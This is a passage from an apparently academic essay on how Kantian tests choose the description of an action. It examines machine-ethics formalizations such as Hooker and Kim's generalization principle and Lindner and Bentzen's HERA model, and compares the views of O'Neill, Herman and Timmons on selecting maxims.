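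However, testing the agent's reasons doesn't work on someone who sincerely holds a strange plan. A borrower might believe that everyone deserves one dishonest treat on turning forty, and so lie to get a loan on that birthday. On any other day, he would go without the money. His birthday is therefore a necessary condition, so the narrow plan is maximal and passes the universalizability test, although the lender loses just as much. Hooker and Kim cannot reply that turning forty is a bad reason to lie, because they say that an agent's reasons "need not be good or convincing", only coherent. Their formal version of maximality does not help either. Under it, if C ⇒ A is someone's plan, then a rule with strictly narrower conditions for the same act is not. To apply this, we must already know that the broader rule is the person's plan.

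Ordinary scruples cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief may also be relying on other conditions: that the shop can bear the loss, that no employee will be punished, and that he will not feel guilty afterwards. They leave these out for simplicity. But if he would not steal without them, they are necessary conditions, and each one shrinks the group of people who steal in the universalized world. A thief with enough scruples could have a plan that applies too rarely for shops to react, so his theft would pass the test while a less scrupulous thief's would fail. It is hard to see how anyone could finish the list of conditions, though perhaps the two men do deserve different judgments.

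The difficulty arises partly because Hooker and his co-authors use two standards for what counts as a reason. Kim and colleagues define reasons as considerations that the agent consciously uses to justify a choice. The day-care check instead depends on what the agent would do in situations he may never have considered. If the driver was consciously thinking only about his boss, the first standard supports the narrow plan and the second supports the broad one. Hooker and Kim draw on O'Neill, who also holds that the maxim to test is the one the agent acts on, but this leaves open which standard to use.

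### How far to generalize

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* applies maximality to a self-driving ambulance. Its designer has written one instruction to use the siren in emergencies and many others to use it on nonemergency trips, each covering one pair of locations, one time of day and one route. Each nonemergency instruction passes because it applies so rarely. Hooker and Kim therefore test the general plan behind them, to use the siren on any nonemergency trip where it saves time. That plan fails because other drivers would learn to ignore ambulances.

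There is no clear reason to stop generalizing there. Presumably the designer wants the siren in emergencies because it saves time then too. If so, "nonemergency" is no longer a necessary condition, and his plan becomes "use the siren whenever it saves time", which Kim and colleagues test in their 2021 paper. This plan also fails, and because it covers emergency trips, the designer acts wrongly even when the ambulance is carrying someone having a heart attack.

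Hooker and Kim could answer that an emergency is a separate reason for using the siren and belongs in a separate plan. That seems right, but it does not follow from maximality. The designer has to decide that saving time for a dying patient and saving time for a routine passenger are different reasons, and that decision looks like a moral judgment.

People can also have several reasons for one act. Hooker and Kim discuss the office workers in Amsterdam who were hiding Anne Frank's family and told the police that they did not know where the family was. Hooker and Kim argue that the lie passes the test because its purpose was to avoid tipping off the police, which it would achieve even if the police did not believe it. This avoids the dispute between Korsgaard and Pruss over whether a murderer would believe such a lie. But the workers presumably also hoped that the police would leave without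 searching the building. If this hope was one of their conditions for lying, the lie fails, because police who expected everyone to lie would probably search. The workers might well have lied without that hope, in which case it was not a necessary condition. We cannot tell this from what they said to the police without knowing more about the workers themselves.

### When the agent is a program

In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent. The test determines whether a person could ethically give the machine its rules. People must also identify the maximal plans. Hooker and Kim say that their approach needs human judgment "only in matters of fact", but the siren example suggests that identifying a plan can also take moral judgment.

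A program is easier to test than a person in one respect, because an engineer can run the ambulance software on the day-care trip and see whether it turns on the siren. But a program can follow a tailored rule more strictly than most people would. If it is coded to deceive only customers who turn forty that day, it will never deceive anyone else, however many trials the engineer runs. The engineer can learn from the trials when the program acts, but still has to ask the designer why the rule mentions birthdays.

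A neural network has no list of conditions to inspect. Hooker and Kim suggest a plan to use the siren if a particular network, trained in a particular way on particular data, recommends it. The designer would then investigate what would happen if every ambulance followed that network. This could reveal bad effects, but it wouldn't identify a reason for using the siren on any given trip. Hooker and Kim say that a network's output causes a robot's behaviour but isn't a reason for it. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine would have to supply its own reasons.

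In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains* (2018), Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. The robot explains that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until they have a rustproof coating. The owner could check this explanation much as Hooker and Kim check the ambulance driver's. If the robot still refuses to wash up after it gets the coating, rust was probably not its only reason.

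### McDonald's objections

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that this approach is too demanding for machines. To apply the generalization principle, a machine would have to know which conditions an agent takes to justify an act, which requires understanding the agent's psychology. It would also have to judge what is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everyone adopts the plan. McDonald thought that no machine of the time could do this. That assessment is now dated, since language models can discuss people's reasons and imaginary worlds at length. However, a model can suggest a plausible reason without having a rule for choosing the right one.

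Hooker's later work answers some of these points, though without naming McDonald. In a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker has a separate system evaluate the test propositions offline, so the machine that acts need not run the test. But Hooker assumes that each rule already states the most general conditions for its act, and so does not explain how to find them.

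Separating the test from the machine is harder for another of Kim and colleagues' principles, respect for autonomy. This principle forbids a plan if the agent must believe it conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. To apply it, the designer also has to describe other people's plans. In one example, a man starts to cross the street to catch a bus, and a bystander pulls him out of the path of a car he has not noticed. The bystander respects the man's autonomy because the man's plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. But if the man was thinking only about the bus, and we include only his conscious reasons, his plan includes nothing about cars. Under the principle, the rescue then counts as a violation of his autonomy.

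McDonald also objects that the generalization principle condemns too little, because it covers contradictions in conception but not contradictions in the will. A plan to ignore people in need passes, since a world of egoists is possible. Kim and colleagues' utilitarian principle would probably condemn this plan. It requires an agent to choose, among the actions that satisfy the other two principles, whichever he can rationally believe will produce the most total utility. McDonald thinks this principle demands too much of people. Relying on it also means that the duty to help no longer comes from Kant's test.

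McDonald also complains that Kim and colleagues leave out the supplementary rules, with their exceptions, that Powers thought Kant's test might need. Hooker replies to the general worry about exceptions in a 2024 paper. The generalization principle, on Hooker's account, assesses an action together with its rationale, so the plan's conditions already include the relevant circumstances. Hooker argues that non-monotonic logic describes how someone reaches a judgment, while a test proposition only has to state the judgment. The program then doesn't have to reason about exceptions, but whoever writes the plan still has to decide which ones to include.

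Finally, McDonald argues that a practice can satisfy all three principles and still be wrong. Suppose everyone who rides in self-driving cars agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than the people inside. Everyone could follow this policy, it saves more lives than it takes, and the pedestrians agreed to it when they bought their own cars. McDonald maintains that it still treats them merely as means, and recommends giving more weight to the Formula of Humanity. But McDonald doubts that a neural network could have the ethical insight this formula requires, both to recognize a person and to distinguish using someone as a means from using them merely as a means.

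## Does the Formula of Humanity avoid the problem?

The Formula of Humanity, which McDonald wanted machine ethics to take more seriously, concerns how an action treats people. Applying it doesn't require imagining a world in which everyone does the same, so a borrower who makes a false promise gains nothing by limiting his maxim to his fortieth birthday. He still deceives the lender, however rare such promises are. Timmons uses the formula to choose the maxim description for the universalizability test, but it may also be able to replace that test.

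Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen programmed a version of the Formula of Humanity, which they describe in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. They were more interested in making the formula precise enough to use in judging a particular action than in what Kant meant. They read it as requiring that everyone an action affects also be part of the action's goal.

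### Goals, causes and effects on people

In their system, a person describes a situation by filling in several lists. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see how thrilled Alice is. The model is:

| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Bob gives Alice flowers |
| Consequences | Alice is happy; Celia is happy |
| Causal equations | Alice is happy if Bob gives the flowers; Celia is happy if Alice is happy |
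| Goal | Celia is happy |
| People | Bob, Alice, Celia |
| Effects on people | Alice's happiness is good for Alice (+); Celia's happiness is good for Celia (+) |

A model can also include background conditions, such as an accident that has already happened. Each effect is either positive or negative but has no magnitude, so a broken promise and a broken leg both count simply as bad.

The program tests whether one thing caused another by switching the first off and recalculating the rest. If Alice were not happy, Celia would not be either, so Alice's happiness is a "but-for" cause of Celia's. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that this test fails when a second cause would have produced the outcome anyway. For example, if a man is already dying of poison, shooting him is not a but-for cause of his death.

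The definitions use a for the action, ⇝ for "is a but-for cause of" and ▷ for "affects", with a plus or minus sign where it matters whether the effect is good or bad:

| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| End(p) | some goal g has g ▷₊ p, and no goal g has g ▷₋ p | At least one goal is good for p, and none is bad for p |
| Means(p), Reading 1 | for some v and some goal g: a ⇝ v, v ▷ p and v ⇝ g | The action, or something it causes, affects p and helps to bring about a goal |
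| Means(p), Reading 2 | for some v: a ⇝ v and v ▷ p | The action, or something it causes, affects p |
| Permitted | for every p: Means(p) → End(p) | Everyone whom the action treats as a means, it also treats as an end |

Bob's plan fails on both readings. He treats Alice as a means because her happiness affects her and causes Celia's, but his only goal is Celia's happiness, which does not benefit Alice. The flowers make nobody worse off. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism would permit giving them, as would the principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of a good aim but not as a means to it.

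### The verdicts

The program gives these results for the main cases:

| Action | Listed goal | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a tram from five people towards one | the five survive | permitted | forbidden |
| Suicide to escape pain | death | forbidden | forbidden |
| Amputating one's own leg to survive | survival | permitted | permitted |
| Giving Alice flowers to please Celia | Celia's happiness | forbidden | forbidden |
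| Borrowing $100 and never repaying it | keeping the money forever | forbidden | forbidden |
| Refusing to save Alice from drowning | none | permitted | permitted |

The tram is the only case in the table where the two readings disagree. The one person's death does not help save the five, who would survive even if that person did too. Under Reading 1, the death is therefore a side effect, while Reading 2 counts everyone affected. Bentzen and Lindner report in another version of the paper that leaving the tram alone passes on both readings. They think Reading 1 is closer to what we ordinarily mean by using someone and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian, and they leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

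Reading 2 is hard to accept as it stands because it covers pleasant effects as well as harmful ones. Suppose a baker knows that the smell of her bread cheers up the man next door, but she bakes only to earn a living. Under Reading 2, she uses him merely as a means. Reading 1 avoids this result but is still demanding. Lindner and Bentzen accept that it requires a passenger to have the taxi driver's earnings among her goals, and someone fighting off a murderer to aim at something good for the murderer, such as keeping him out of jail.

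Bob does nothing wrong under either reading when he lets Alice drown, since he is not using her for anything. To cover such cases, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which requires an agent to choose, from the permitted actions, one whose goals are good for the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that is good for one person and refusing has no such goal, so Bob must rescue her. If we apply the principle to the tram and assume that doing nothing has no goal, diverting the tram becomes compulsory under Reading 1, although Reading 2 forbids it.

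The principle counts only the people who benefit from a goal, so it can require seriously wrong actions. Suppose Bob walks past the drowning Alice because he is going home to cook dinner for three friends. His refusal to help now serves a goal that benefits three people, so the principle requires him to let her drown. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, that an action should protect as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances. This would favour the rescue, but they do not explain what to do when the two conditions conflict.

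They could not handle Kant's example of neglected talents. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy. Both ways of life have a goal that is good for Bob, so nothing in the system favours art. They could have got the right verdict by adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings, but they chose not to because Kant presents developing one's talents as a duty to oneself, and the verdict would have rested on the wrong reason.

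### The description moves into the lists

The system does prevent some descriptions from changing the verdict. The man who plays his trumpet at three in the morning could call it "practice", which left the neighbours out of the maxim in the universalizability test. Here, the name of the action doesn't matter, because the definitions refer only to causes, goals and effects. If the model includes the neighbours' lost sleep, Reading 2 forbids the playing. Reading 1 still permits it, since their lost sleep does not help him to improve.

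However, someone has to include the neighbours in the model. Lindner and Bentzen count only effects that the agent knows about, so a trumpet player who has never thought about his neighbours does not treat them as means. If the list of effects is empty, the program permits every action because nobody counts as a means.

The list of goals matters just as much. When Lindner and Bentzen add Alice's happiness to Bob's goals and change nothing else in the model, he treats her as an end as well as a means, and the program permits him to give the flowers. They intend this result, and caring about Alice does differ from merely using her. But Bob's plan works only if Alice is happy, so in a sense he was already aiming at her happiness. To list an agent's goals, the programmer has to decide whether to include aims the agent has only for the sake of something else.

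The suicide case depends on a similar decision. Bob wants to die because he is in great pain and wants relief, yet the model lists death as his goal. Kant also describes the man in his suicide example as trying to escape a miserable condition. Suppose we build the model around that motive:

- The suicide causes Bob's death, and his death causes relief from pain.
- His only goal is relief.
- The suicide and the death are bad for Bob, and relief is good for him.

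The verdict then follows from the definitions:

1. The suicide affects Bob and causes his relief, so he treats himself as a means on both readings.
2. Relief is a goal and is good for him, so he meets the first condition for being an end.
3. Death is bad for him but is not a goal, so no goal is bad for him and he meets the second condition.
4. Bob is the only person in the model, and he is both a means and an end. The program permits the suicide.

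This is how the amputation passes, with relief in place of survival. One might try to block the result by counting death as a goal too, since Bob plans it as the way to get relief. But then the loss of his leg should count as a goal of the amputation, and the flowers should pass because Bob plans Alice's happiness as the way to please Celia. If we assume that relief and survival are good for Bob, and that death and losing a leg are bad for him, neither rule matches the published verdicts:

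| What counts as a goal | Flowers | Suicide | Amputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final aim | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| The final aim and the planned steps towards it | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| The published verdicts | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

Lindner and Bentzen have a better reply. They argue that death cannot benefit Bob because it destroys him, and they could say the same about relief that he will not be there to feel. Without the plus sign next to relief, the program forbids the suicide again, and the first rule matches all three verdicts. But people disagree about suicide largely because they disagree about whether death can be good for someone in terrible pain, and the programmer settles that question by entering or leaving out the plus sign.

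Even the way the causal equations are written can change a verdict. In the drowning case, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does *not rescue* her. Since he must either rescue or refrain, we could instead write that she drowns if there has been an accident and he *refrains*. The two equations predict the same outcome for each choice, but the program tests causes by switching off one item at a time. With the first equation, switching off "refrain" does not switch on "rescue", so Alice still drowns and Bob's refusal is not a cause. With the second, switching off "refrain" saves her, so his refusal is a cause of her drowning and Reading 2 forbids it. Olson explicitly assumed that omissions can be causes, but here the choice of equation settles that question implicitly.

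### The software and its extension to plans

Lindner and Bentzen's program is part of HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library for robots and other artificial agents. A user writes the lists in a short text file, and HERA checks whether the definitions hold. For the original suicide model, it returns "true" for Bob's being a means and "false" for his being an end, so it forbids the action. The University of Edinburgh's course slides, *Machine Ethics*, include an exercise in which students encode the suicide and false promise cases themselves, as HERA's users must.

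*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends this kind of reasoning from single actions to sequences. Judging each step separately can be misleading, because a robot may need to do something that looks bad by itself to achieve something better later. The paper covers utilitarianism, the principle of double effect and several rules against causing harm, but not the Formula of Humanity. The user still supplies the goals and the moral value of each action and fact.

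They also found that a rule against bad actions is easy to check, because the program only has to look up the value of each step. To find out whether a harm was a means to the goal, the program may have to try removing many combinations of effects, and the number of combinations doubles with each effect it considers. A rule about means could therefore be slow to check for long plans, even with a perfect description.

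Their model of the footbridge variant of the tram case shows that the description matters here too. An agent pushes a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the tram before it hits five people. The model represents the result of the push as a single fact, that the man is "dead on the track". If the program removes this fact, the man is still on the bridge and the five die. The harmful fact is therefore a means to saving them, and the rule against using harm as a means forbids the push.

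Suppose we split that fact into "on the track" and "dead", and mark only his death as bad. If the program removes his death, his body still stops the tram and the five survive. His death then counts as a side effect and the rule permits the push, although the man falls and dies just as before. Reading 1 has the same weakness if his death is the only listed effect on him.

### Would consent work better?

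Kant instead says the false promise is wrong because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*). In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023), who want the Formula of Humanity to guide measures of fairness in machine learning, also point to the lender's missing consent. Lindner and Bentzen's rule doesn't mention consent, and their model of the false promise contains no promise. In the model, Bob borrows money and keeps it, and both are bad for Alice. A model of him openly robbing her could have the same effects and the same goal.

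Leaving out consent makes the rule too strict in some cases. Suppose Alice gladly lends Bob $100 for a month, without interest, so that he can pay his rent. Going without the money is slightly bad for her and his goal does nothing for her, so the program forbids him to borrow it, even if he repays on time. Leaving out consent also makes the rule too lenient. Suppose a surgeon amputates Bob's leg to save his life after Bob has refused the operation. The surgery is bad for Bob but its goal is good for him, so the program permits it, just as it permits Bob to amputate his own leg.

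Any account based on consent must first define when one person uses another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. On Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, the usher treats the spectator as a means, because the push affects her and helps save the child. The program therefore forbids the rescue unless the usher also has a goal that is good for the spectator. Some philosophers say that we use someone only if we intend their presence or participation to contribute to our end. On this view, the usher did not use the spectator, because she was just in the way. This view is sensible, but to apply it, a programmer would need to know what the usher intended.

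### Which end, and consent to what?

Some philosophers explain the lender's position by saying that we treat someone merely as a means if they cannot share the end for which we use them. This requires choosing among the agent's ends, since a false promiser may ultimately want to cure cancer, and the lender may want that too. One version therefore considers only the proximate end, which is what the agent aims to bring about directly by using the person. The proximate end of the false promise is presumably to get money without ever repaying it, which the lender cannot share without giving up on being repaid. But the promiser also directly aims to get the money, and an honest lender shares that end when he hands it over. We still have to decide whether "without ever repaying it" belongs in the description.

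Sharing ends also seems the wrong standard for competitions. Two tennis players may each want to be the top player of the year, so neither can share the other's end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the account seems to imply that both act wrongly, even if they play fairly.

Korsgaard and O'Neill instead ask whether the other person *could* consent. Someone who believes a lie cannot consent to it, because they do not know what is being done to them. Kleingeld objects in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that Korsgaard's version condemns too little. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. A radical altruist could agree to this, so the action does not make consent impossible. On Korsgaard's account, the surgeon therefore does not use the man merely as a means, even if the man refuses. Korsgaard could answer that the action was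 "taking the organs of a man who refuses", to which nobody can consent. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which description of the surgery is used, which is the relevant-description problem again.

Kleingeld's own account requires actual consent. An agent uses another person merely as a means if the agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make that use conditional on the person's genuine consent to being used in a particular way for the agent's end. It isn't enough that the person happens to consent. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who orders dangerous medical experiments on prisoners. One prisoner, a utilitarian, agrees because the results will help many people, but the dictator would have used him anyway, so she uses him merely as a means, just as she does the others.

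This account handles the loan and the amputation well. Bob may borrow Alice's money if he would not take it without her agreement, and the surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. It also rules out the trick with the flowers, because adding Alice's happiness to Bob's goals does not mean she agreed to help him please Celia. But a programmer would need to know what Bob would have done if Alice had said no. That depends on the principle he acts on, so the program again needs something very like his maxim.

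It would also need to determine what Alice agreed to. *Not What I Agreed To*, a paper about deception and sexual consent, argues for focusing more on what a person consents to and less on what makes consent genuine. Suppose Alice lends Bob money "to get through the month", and he spends part of it on a birthday present for a man she detests. He repays her on time. She agreed to help him through the month but not to pay for that present, and both descriptions fit what he did with her money. Kleingeld's definition refers to a particular way of being used and a particular end, but does not settle how much detail Alice's consent must cover.

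Requiring actual consent runs into harder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stands so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses that person without asking, which hardly seems wrong. A doctor who tests a new technique on an unconscious patient, because nothing else could save him, also acts without consent. One proposal makes exceptions for people who cannot consent and for cases where reason requires or forbids consent, but a program would then need a way to determine what reason requires.

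Consent helps even less with suicide, since Bob agrees to what he does to himself. Kleingeld sets aside the use of oneself as a separate topic. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that cases like this count against accounts based on actual or possible consent, because Kant thought that people who kill themselves, or who are servile, can willingly make themselves mere means. Accounts that require *rational* consent escape this objection, since such people may consent irrationally, but the paper rejects those accounts for other reasons, including circularity. It also disputes the translation of the German verb *einstimmen* as "consent" in Kant's remark about the lender. The verb is closer to "align", and "consent" would be strained or make no sense in most of twenty other passages where Kant uses the word or its relatives.

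The same paper proposes that no other criterion replace consent. Whether an action uses someone merely as a means is then a matter of judgment, which requires understanding the agent's culture, beliefs and intentions. A consent rule would also require judgment, since there is "no algorithmic, failsafe method" for applying one. By contrast, *Never Merely as a Means* (2022) maintains that we cannot apply the principle meaningfully without tenable criteria. A programmer needs such criteria to exist.

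A consent rule would also need something like the meritorious principle. Kleingeld agrees with Lindner and Bentzen that refusing to rescue someone is not a way of using them. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that, on Kleingeld's reading, the command to treat people as ends would also apply only to people we use. The formula would then never require us to help a drowning stranger.

Testing for consent probably does not require fewer stipulations overall. It removes the list of good and bad effects, so nobody has to decide whether relief is good for a dead man, but the programmer must now establish who is being used, what they agreed to and whether the agent would have respected a refusal. It does have an advantage over testing a maxim, because Alice can say for herself what she agreed to, and the agent and the programmer no longer have sole control over the description. This works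 only for people who can be asked, which excludes an unconscious patient and anyone whose surprise party would be spoiled by asking. The wording of the question also matters, since Alice might well say yes to "May Bob have $100?" and no to "May Bob have $100 and never pay it back?"

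## Do Kantians have a rule for choosing the description?

Asking Alice what she agreed to gives her a say in the wording of the maxim, but somebody still has to choose it. Kantian philosophers have proposed several ways to choose it, which we can compare as rules.

Suppose that a garage tells Marta that the brakes of her car are failing. She sells the car to Leo for the full price. He doesn't ask about the brakes, and she doesn't mention them. She also knows that he is spending the last of his savings. Buyers in her town pay full price without an inspection only as long as hidden faults are uncommon. At least three maxims fit what she does:

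- "When I want to sell my car, I will accept a buyer's offer, in order to get money." If everyone did this, people would go on selling cars, so the maxim passes.
- "When I sell a car, I will leave the buyer to check it, in order to sell it." Buyers would hire mechanics and still buy cars, so this maxim passes too.
- "When my car has a dangerous fault that the buyer doesn't know about, I will hide it, in order to get the full price." Buyers would expect hidden faults and refuse to pay full price without an inspection, so the maxim fails.

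Onora O'Neill, Barbara Herman and Mark Timmons would each choose among these maxims differently:

| Rule | What it takes in | What it returns | Moral knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | The action and the agent's state of mind | The maxim the agent acts on | None |
| Herman | The situation and a set of learned rules about what to notice | A maxim that mentions whatever the rules pick out | Whatever went into the rules |
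| Timmons | The facts about the action | A maxim that mentions all and only the facts that bear on humanity | An account of what humanity is and what affects it |

### The maxim the agent acts on

O'Neill, whom Anscombe had tutored at Oxford, recalls in *Acting on Principle* that when she started work on Kant's test in the late 1960s, hardly any English-speaking philosopher thought it could guide action. She had hoped for a few months that rational choice theory would do better, but gave up on it partly because it assumes that someone can list all of an agent's options, which raises the same worry about descriptions.

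She worked from the Formula of Universal Law alone. *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2013), a chapter of the same book, explains that the implications of a formal requirement are easier to work out than those of a richer one. If the formula yielded no useful results, it should at least be possible to show that precisely.

O'Neill argues that the formula already contains a selection rule. Kant tells people to act only on maxims that they can will as laws, so the maxim to test is the one on which the agent acts or proposes to act. If Marta sold the car on a Thursday to a man with a beard, neither fact belongs in the test unless it is part of her principle. Applying this rule requires knowledge of Marta's mind but not of morality, which is a considerable advantage. Hooker and Kim later built their test for machines on a similar idea.

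The drawback is that a maxim reflects how the agent sees the situation, and the agent may be wrong. Suppose the garage mixed up two reports and told Marta that her brakes were fine. Her maxim is then to sell a sound car at a fair price, which passes the test even though Leo drives away in a dangerous car. O'Neill accepts this result. In a passage that Timmons quotes, she describes Kant's theory as an account of "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". The test is for someone who is deciding what to do, and it may mislead someone who assesses the act later with better information.

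*Right decisions and assessments of right* (2013), the last chapter of O'Neill's book, lists four kinds of case in which Kant's theory seems to give bad guidance or none. Marta could run into all of them:

- Her maxim may not match the situation, as when she thinks the brakes are fine.
- Her act may not match her maxim. She means to give Leo the garage's report but hands him the one for her other car.
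- She may be wrong about which means will work. She tops up the brake fluid in the belief that this repairs the brakes.
- Her duties may conflict. She has promised her sister the money by tonight, and telling Leo about the brakes would lose the sale.

These cases don't raise the same problem for Kant's theory of moral worth, in which an action's worth depends on the principle behind it. If Marta hands over the wrong report by mistake, her principle is no less honest.

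How much this matters depends on who is using the test. Marta cannot act on information she doesn't have, so O'Neill seems right that she can do no better than act on a maxim she has examined carefully. But a company that wants a program to catch dangerous sales needs it to catch them even when the sellers have all decided rightly.

Self-deception is harder to excuse than ignorance. Suppose Marta has persuaded herself that checking a car is the buyer's business, and would sincerely report the second maxim as hers. If it is now her maxim, it passes the test, and she has benefited from being good at making excuses. If her real maxim is still to hide the fault, the sale fails the test, but neither she nor we can discover this by asking her what her maxim is.

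O'Neill suggests that people should check their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception. Timmons objects that this brings back the original problem. Marta was also ignorant of what her nerve cells were doing when she shook Leo's hand, and nobody thinks she should have looked into that. She needs to worry only about *morally relevant* ignorance, so she needs an account of what is morally relevant, which O'Neill's rule was supposed to work without.

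O'Neill later revised her account. In *Consistency in action* (1990), she treated a maxim as a fundamental intention that guides the more specific ones a person forms in particular situations, and in 2013 she wrote that she would no longer take "quite so austere and formal an approach" to the structure of maxims. On the revised account, Marta's plan to hand over the keys at noon is too specific to be her maxim. Tailoring also becomes less likely, since a detail such as a fortieth birthday is rarely part of a person's fundamental intentions. The revision may also help with self-deception, because a fundamental principle should show up in more than one decision, so we could look at what Marta said about the gears when she sold her bicycle.

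Timmons replies that fundamental intentions can also be more or less general, and that it isn't clear which level of generality to test. Marta might be acting on the principle of never volunteering information that will cost her money, and she might do so to provide for her children. Both the principle and the aim behind it guide the sale, and both could guide the rest of her life. A world in which everyone provides for their children is workable. But if nobody volunteered information that would cost them money, buyers wouldn't take a seller's silence as a good sign, and Marta wouldn't get her price.

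### Learning what to notice

Someone who doesn't see that failing brakes matter will leave them out of her maxim, and the universalizability test cannot add them. Herman therefore argued in the 1980s that people need some moral training before they can use the test. They need to learn "rules of moral salience", which mark certain features of a situation, such as deceiving someone or causing an injury, as ones that a maxim must mention, but do not determine whether the act is permissible. O'Neill returns to Anscombe's objection in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) and quotes Herman's statement that the rules provide "the descriptive moral categories" people need to form maxims suitable for testing. Children start to learn such rules long before they could test a maxim, for example when they learn that hitting matters and that the colour of someone's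 socks usually doesn't.

In Marta's case, rules about deception and danger identify the hidden fault as relevant, so she should test the third maxim, which fails. She can't avoid this by thinking of the sale as leaving the buyer to check, because the rules require her maxim to mention the fault.

A list of rules isn't enough, though. *Moral Literacy* (Herman 1997) compares moral competence to other kinds of literacy. A person who can name and date the great operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. A program that stored the word "deception" but couldn't detect deception in a car sale would be in a similar position. Marta told no lie, so the program would have to detect that her silence about the brakes could deceive Leo, while her silence about what she paid for the car probably would not.

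Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, argues that no finite set of rules could cover everything that matters, because almost anything can matter in the right context. Yellow shoelaces are normally trivial, but they matter if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers whatever a person has promised. Tsu replies that someone who takes promises seriously might still fail to notice his shoelaces after a long day. That is a fair point about human attention, which is Tsu's subject, but it is a weaker objection to using the rule to select descriptions, because a program that looked up the content of every promise would not miss the laces through tiredness.

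Tsu's other objection is that the rules have exceptions. A lie in a game of bluffing isn't especially significant, and neither is the pain of a needle when a nurse takes blood. Herman agrees, but thinks rules that included every exception would be too complicated to guide anyone's perception. Tsu warns that rules that leave exceptions out could lead to "moral hallucination", in which people see significance that isn't there.

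Herman might accept a few false alarms, since the universalizability test comes afterwards and could clear the card player. A maxim of bluffing in games that allow it would pass, but that maxim includes the game. If the rules pick out only the lie, the maxim is "I will lie in order to win", and the test may reject it even though the player has done nothing wrong. So the rules also have to pick out whatever makes a lie innocent, which brings back the exceptions that Herman left out.

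A more basic question is why anyone should trust the rules. If their authority comes only from upbringing, people with a bad upbringing will have bad rules. Herman acknowledges in *Moral Literacy* that some of the values people grow up with come from unjust institutions. She makes a related objection to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, for whom morality depends on which motives people approve of. Hume needs shared rules to keep people's approval stable, but Herman argues that the interests of "power, wealth, and status" can shape those rules. Suppose that under a society's rules, giving to a large charity shows moral concern but giving change to beggars does not. People will find explanations for the distinction, and some will be rationalizations.

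Rules of moral salience are open to the same objection if only custom supports them. Marta might come from a family of car dealers who taught her that a buyer's ignorance is the buyer's problem. The hidden fault would not seem significant to her, so she would leave it out of her maxim, and the sale would pass Kant's test. The test couldn't correct her, because it applies only to the maxim her rules helped her write.

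Herman therefore needs a source of authority other than custom. According to Tsu, a feature belongs in the rules if it is relevant to the Formula of Humanity. *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* instead attributes to Herman the view that the rules rest on the moral law itself. On this account, she relies on Kant's "fact of reason", his claim that we are directly aware of being bound by the moral law and cannot derive this awareness from anything more basic. O'Neill reads Kant's passages on the fact of reason as concerning the status of practical reason, not judgment. On either reading, Marta could not work out whether brakes belong in her maxim just from being aware that some law binds her. She is more likely to be able to decide this using the Formula of Humanity.

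### Letting the Formula of Humanity choose

Timmons relies on the Formula of Humanity alone to solve the problem. He distinguishes a criterion of right action, which states what makes actions right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for finding out whether they are right. The two can be very different. Suppose the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, but people are so bad at calculating this that they produce more happiness by pursuing their own interests. Then the criterion is utilitarian, but the best decision procedure is egoistic.

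On Timmons's interpretation, the Formula of Humanity is primarily Kant's criterion of right and wrong, and the Formula of Universal Law is his decision procedure. An action is right or wrong because of how it affects humanity, so a maxim should mention all and only the features that bear on humanity. "Humanity" here means people's rational capacities, above all their autonomy, the capacity to act on reasons that do not come from their desires. Timmons also includes the animal and social tendencies that support autonomy in human beings, such as the tendency to preserve oneself.

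Timmons finds a partial list of relevant features in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant sets out particular duties. Words such as "lying", "servility", "ingratitude" and "avarice" are ready-made descriptions of ways to fail to respect humanity. The fact that an action is a lie always counts against it, though Timmons thinks other considerations can sometimes outweigh that fact. Other features are relevant only in some cases. For example, a person's age matters to Kant's question of whether people should economize on food in old age or already in youth, but not to most other questions.

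Marta's silence deprives Leo of an important decision and puts his life at risk, so the maxim should include both facts but not the day of the week. The failing brakes affect Leo whether or not Marta knows about them. Timmons can therefore hope for a verdict on the act itself, which O'Neill gave up.

This creates a difficulty when Marta doesn't know about the fault, because she can't act on a principle that mentions it. If we add the fault to the description anyway, we may assess the sale better, but we are no longer testing *her* maxim. Kant's formula applies to the maxims people act on, so it isn't clear that it applies to the new one.

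### Does the test still do any work?

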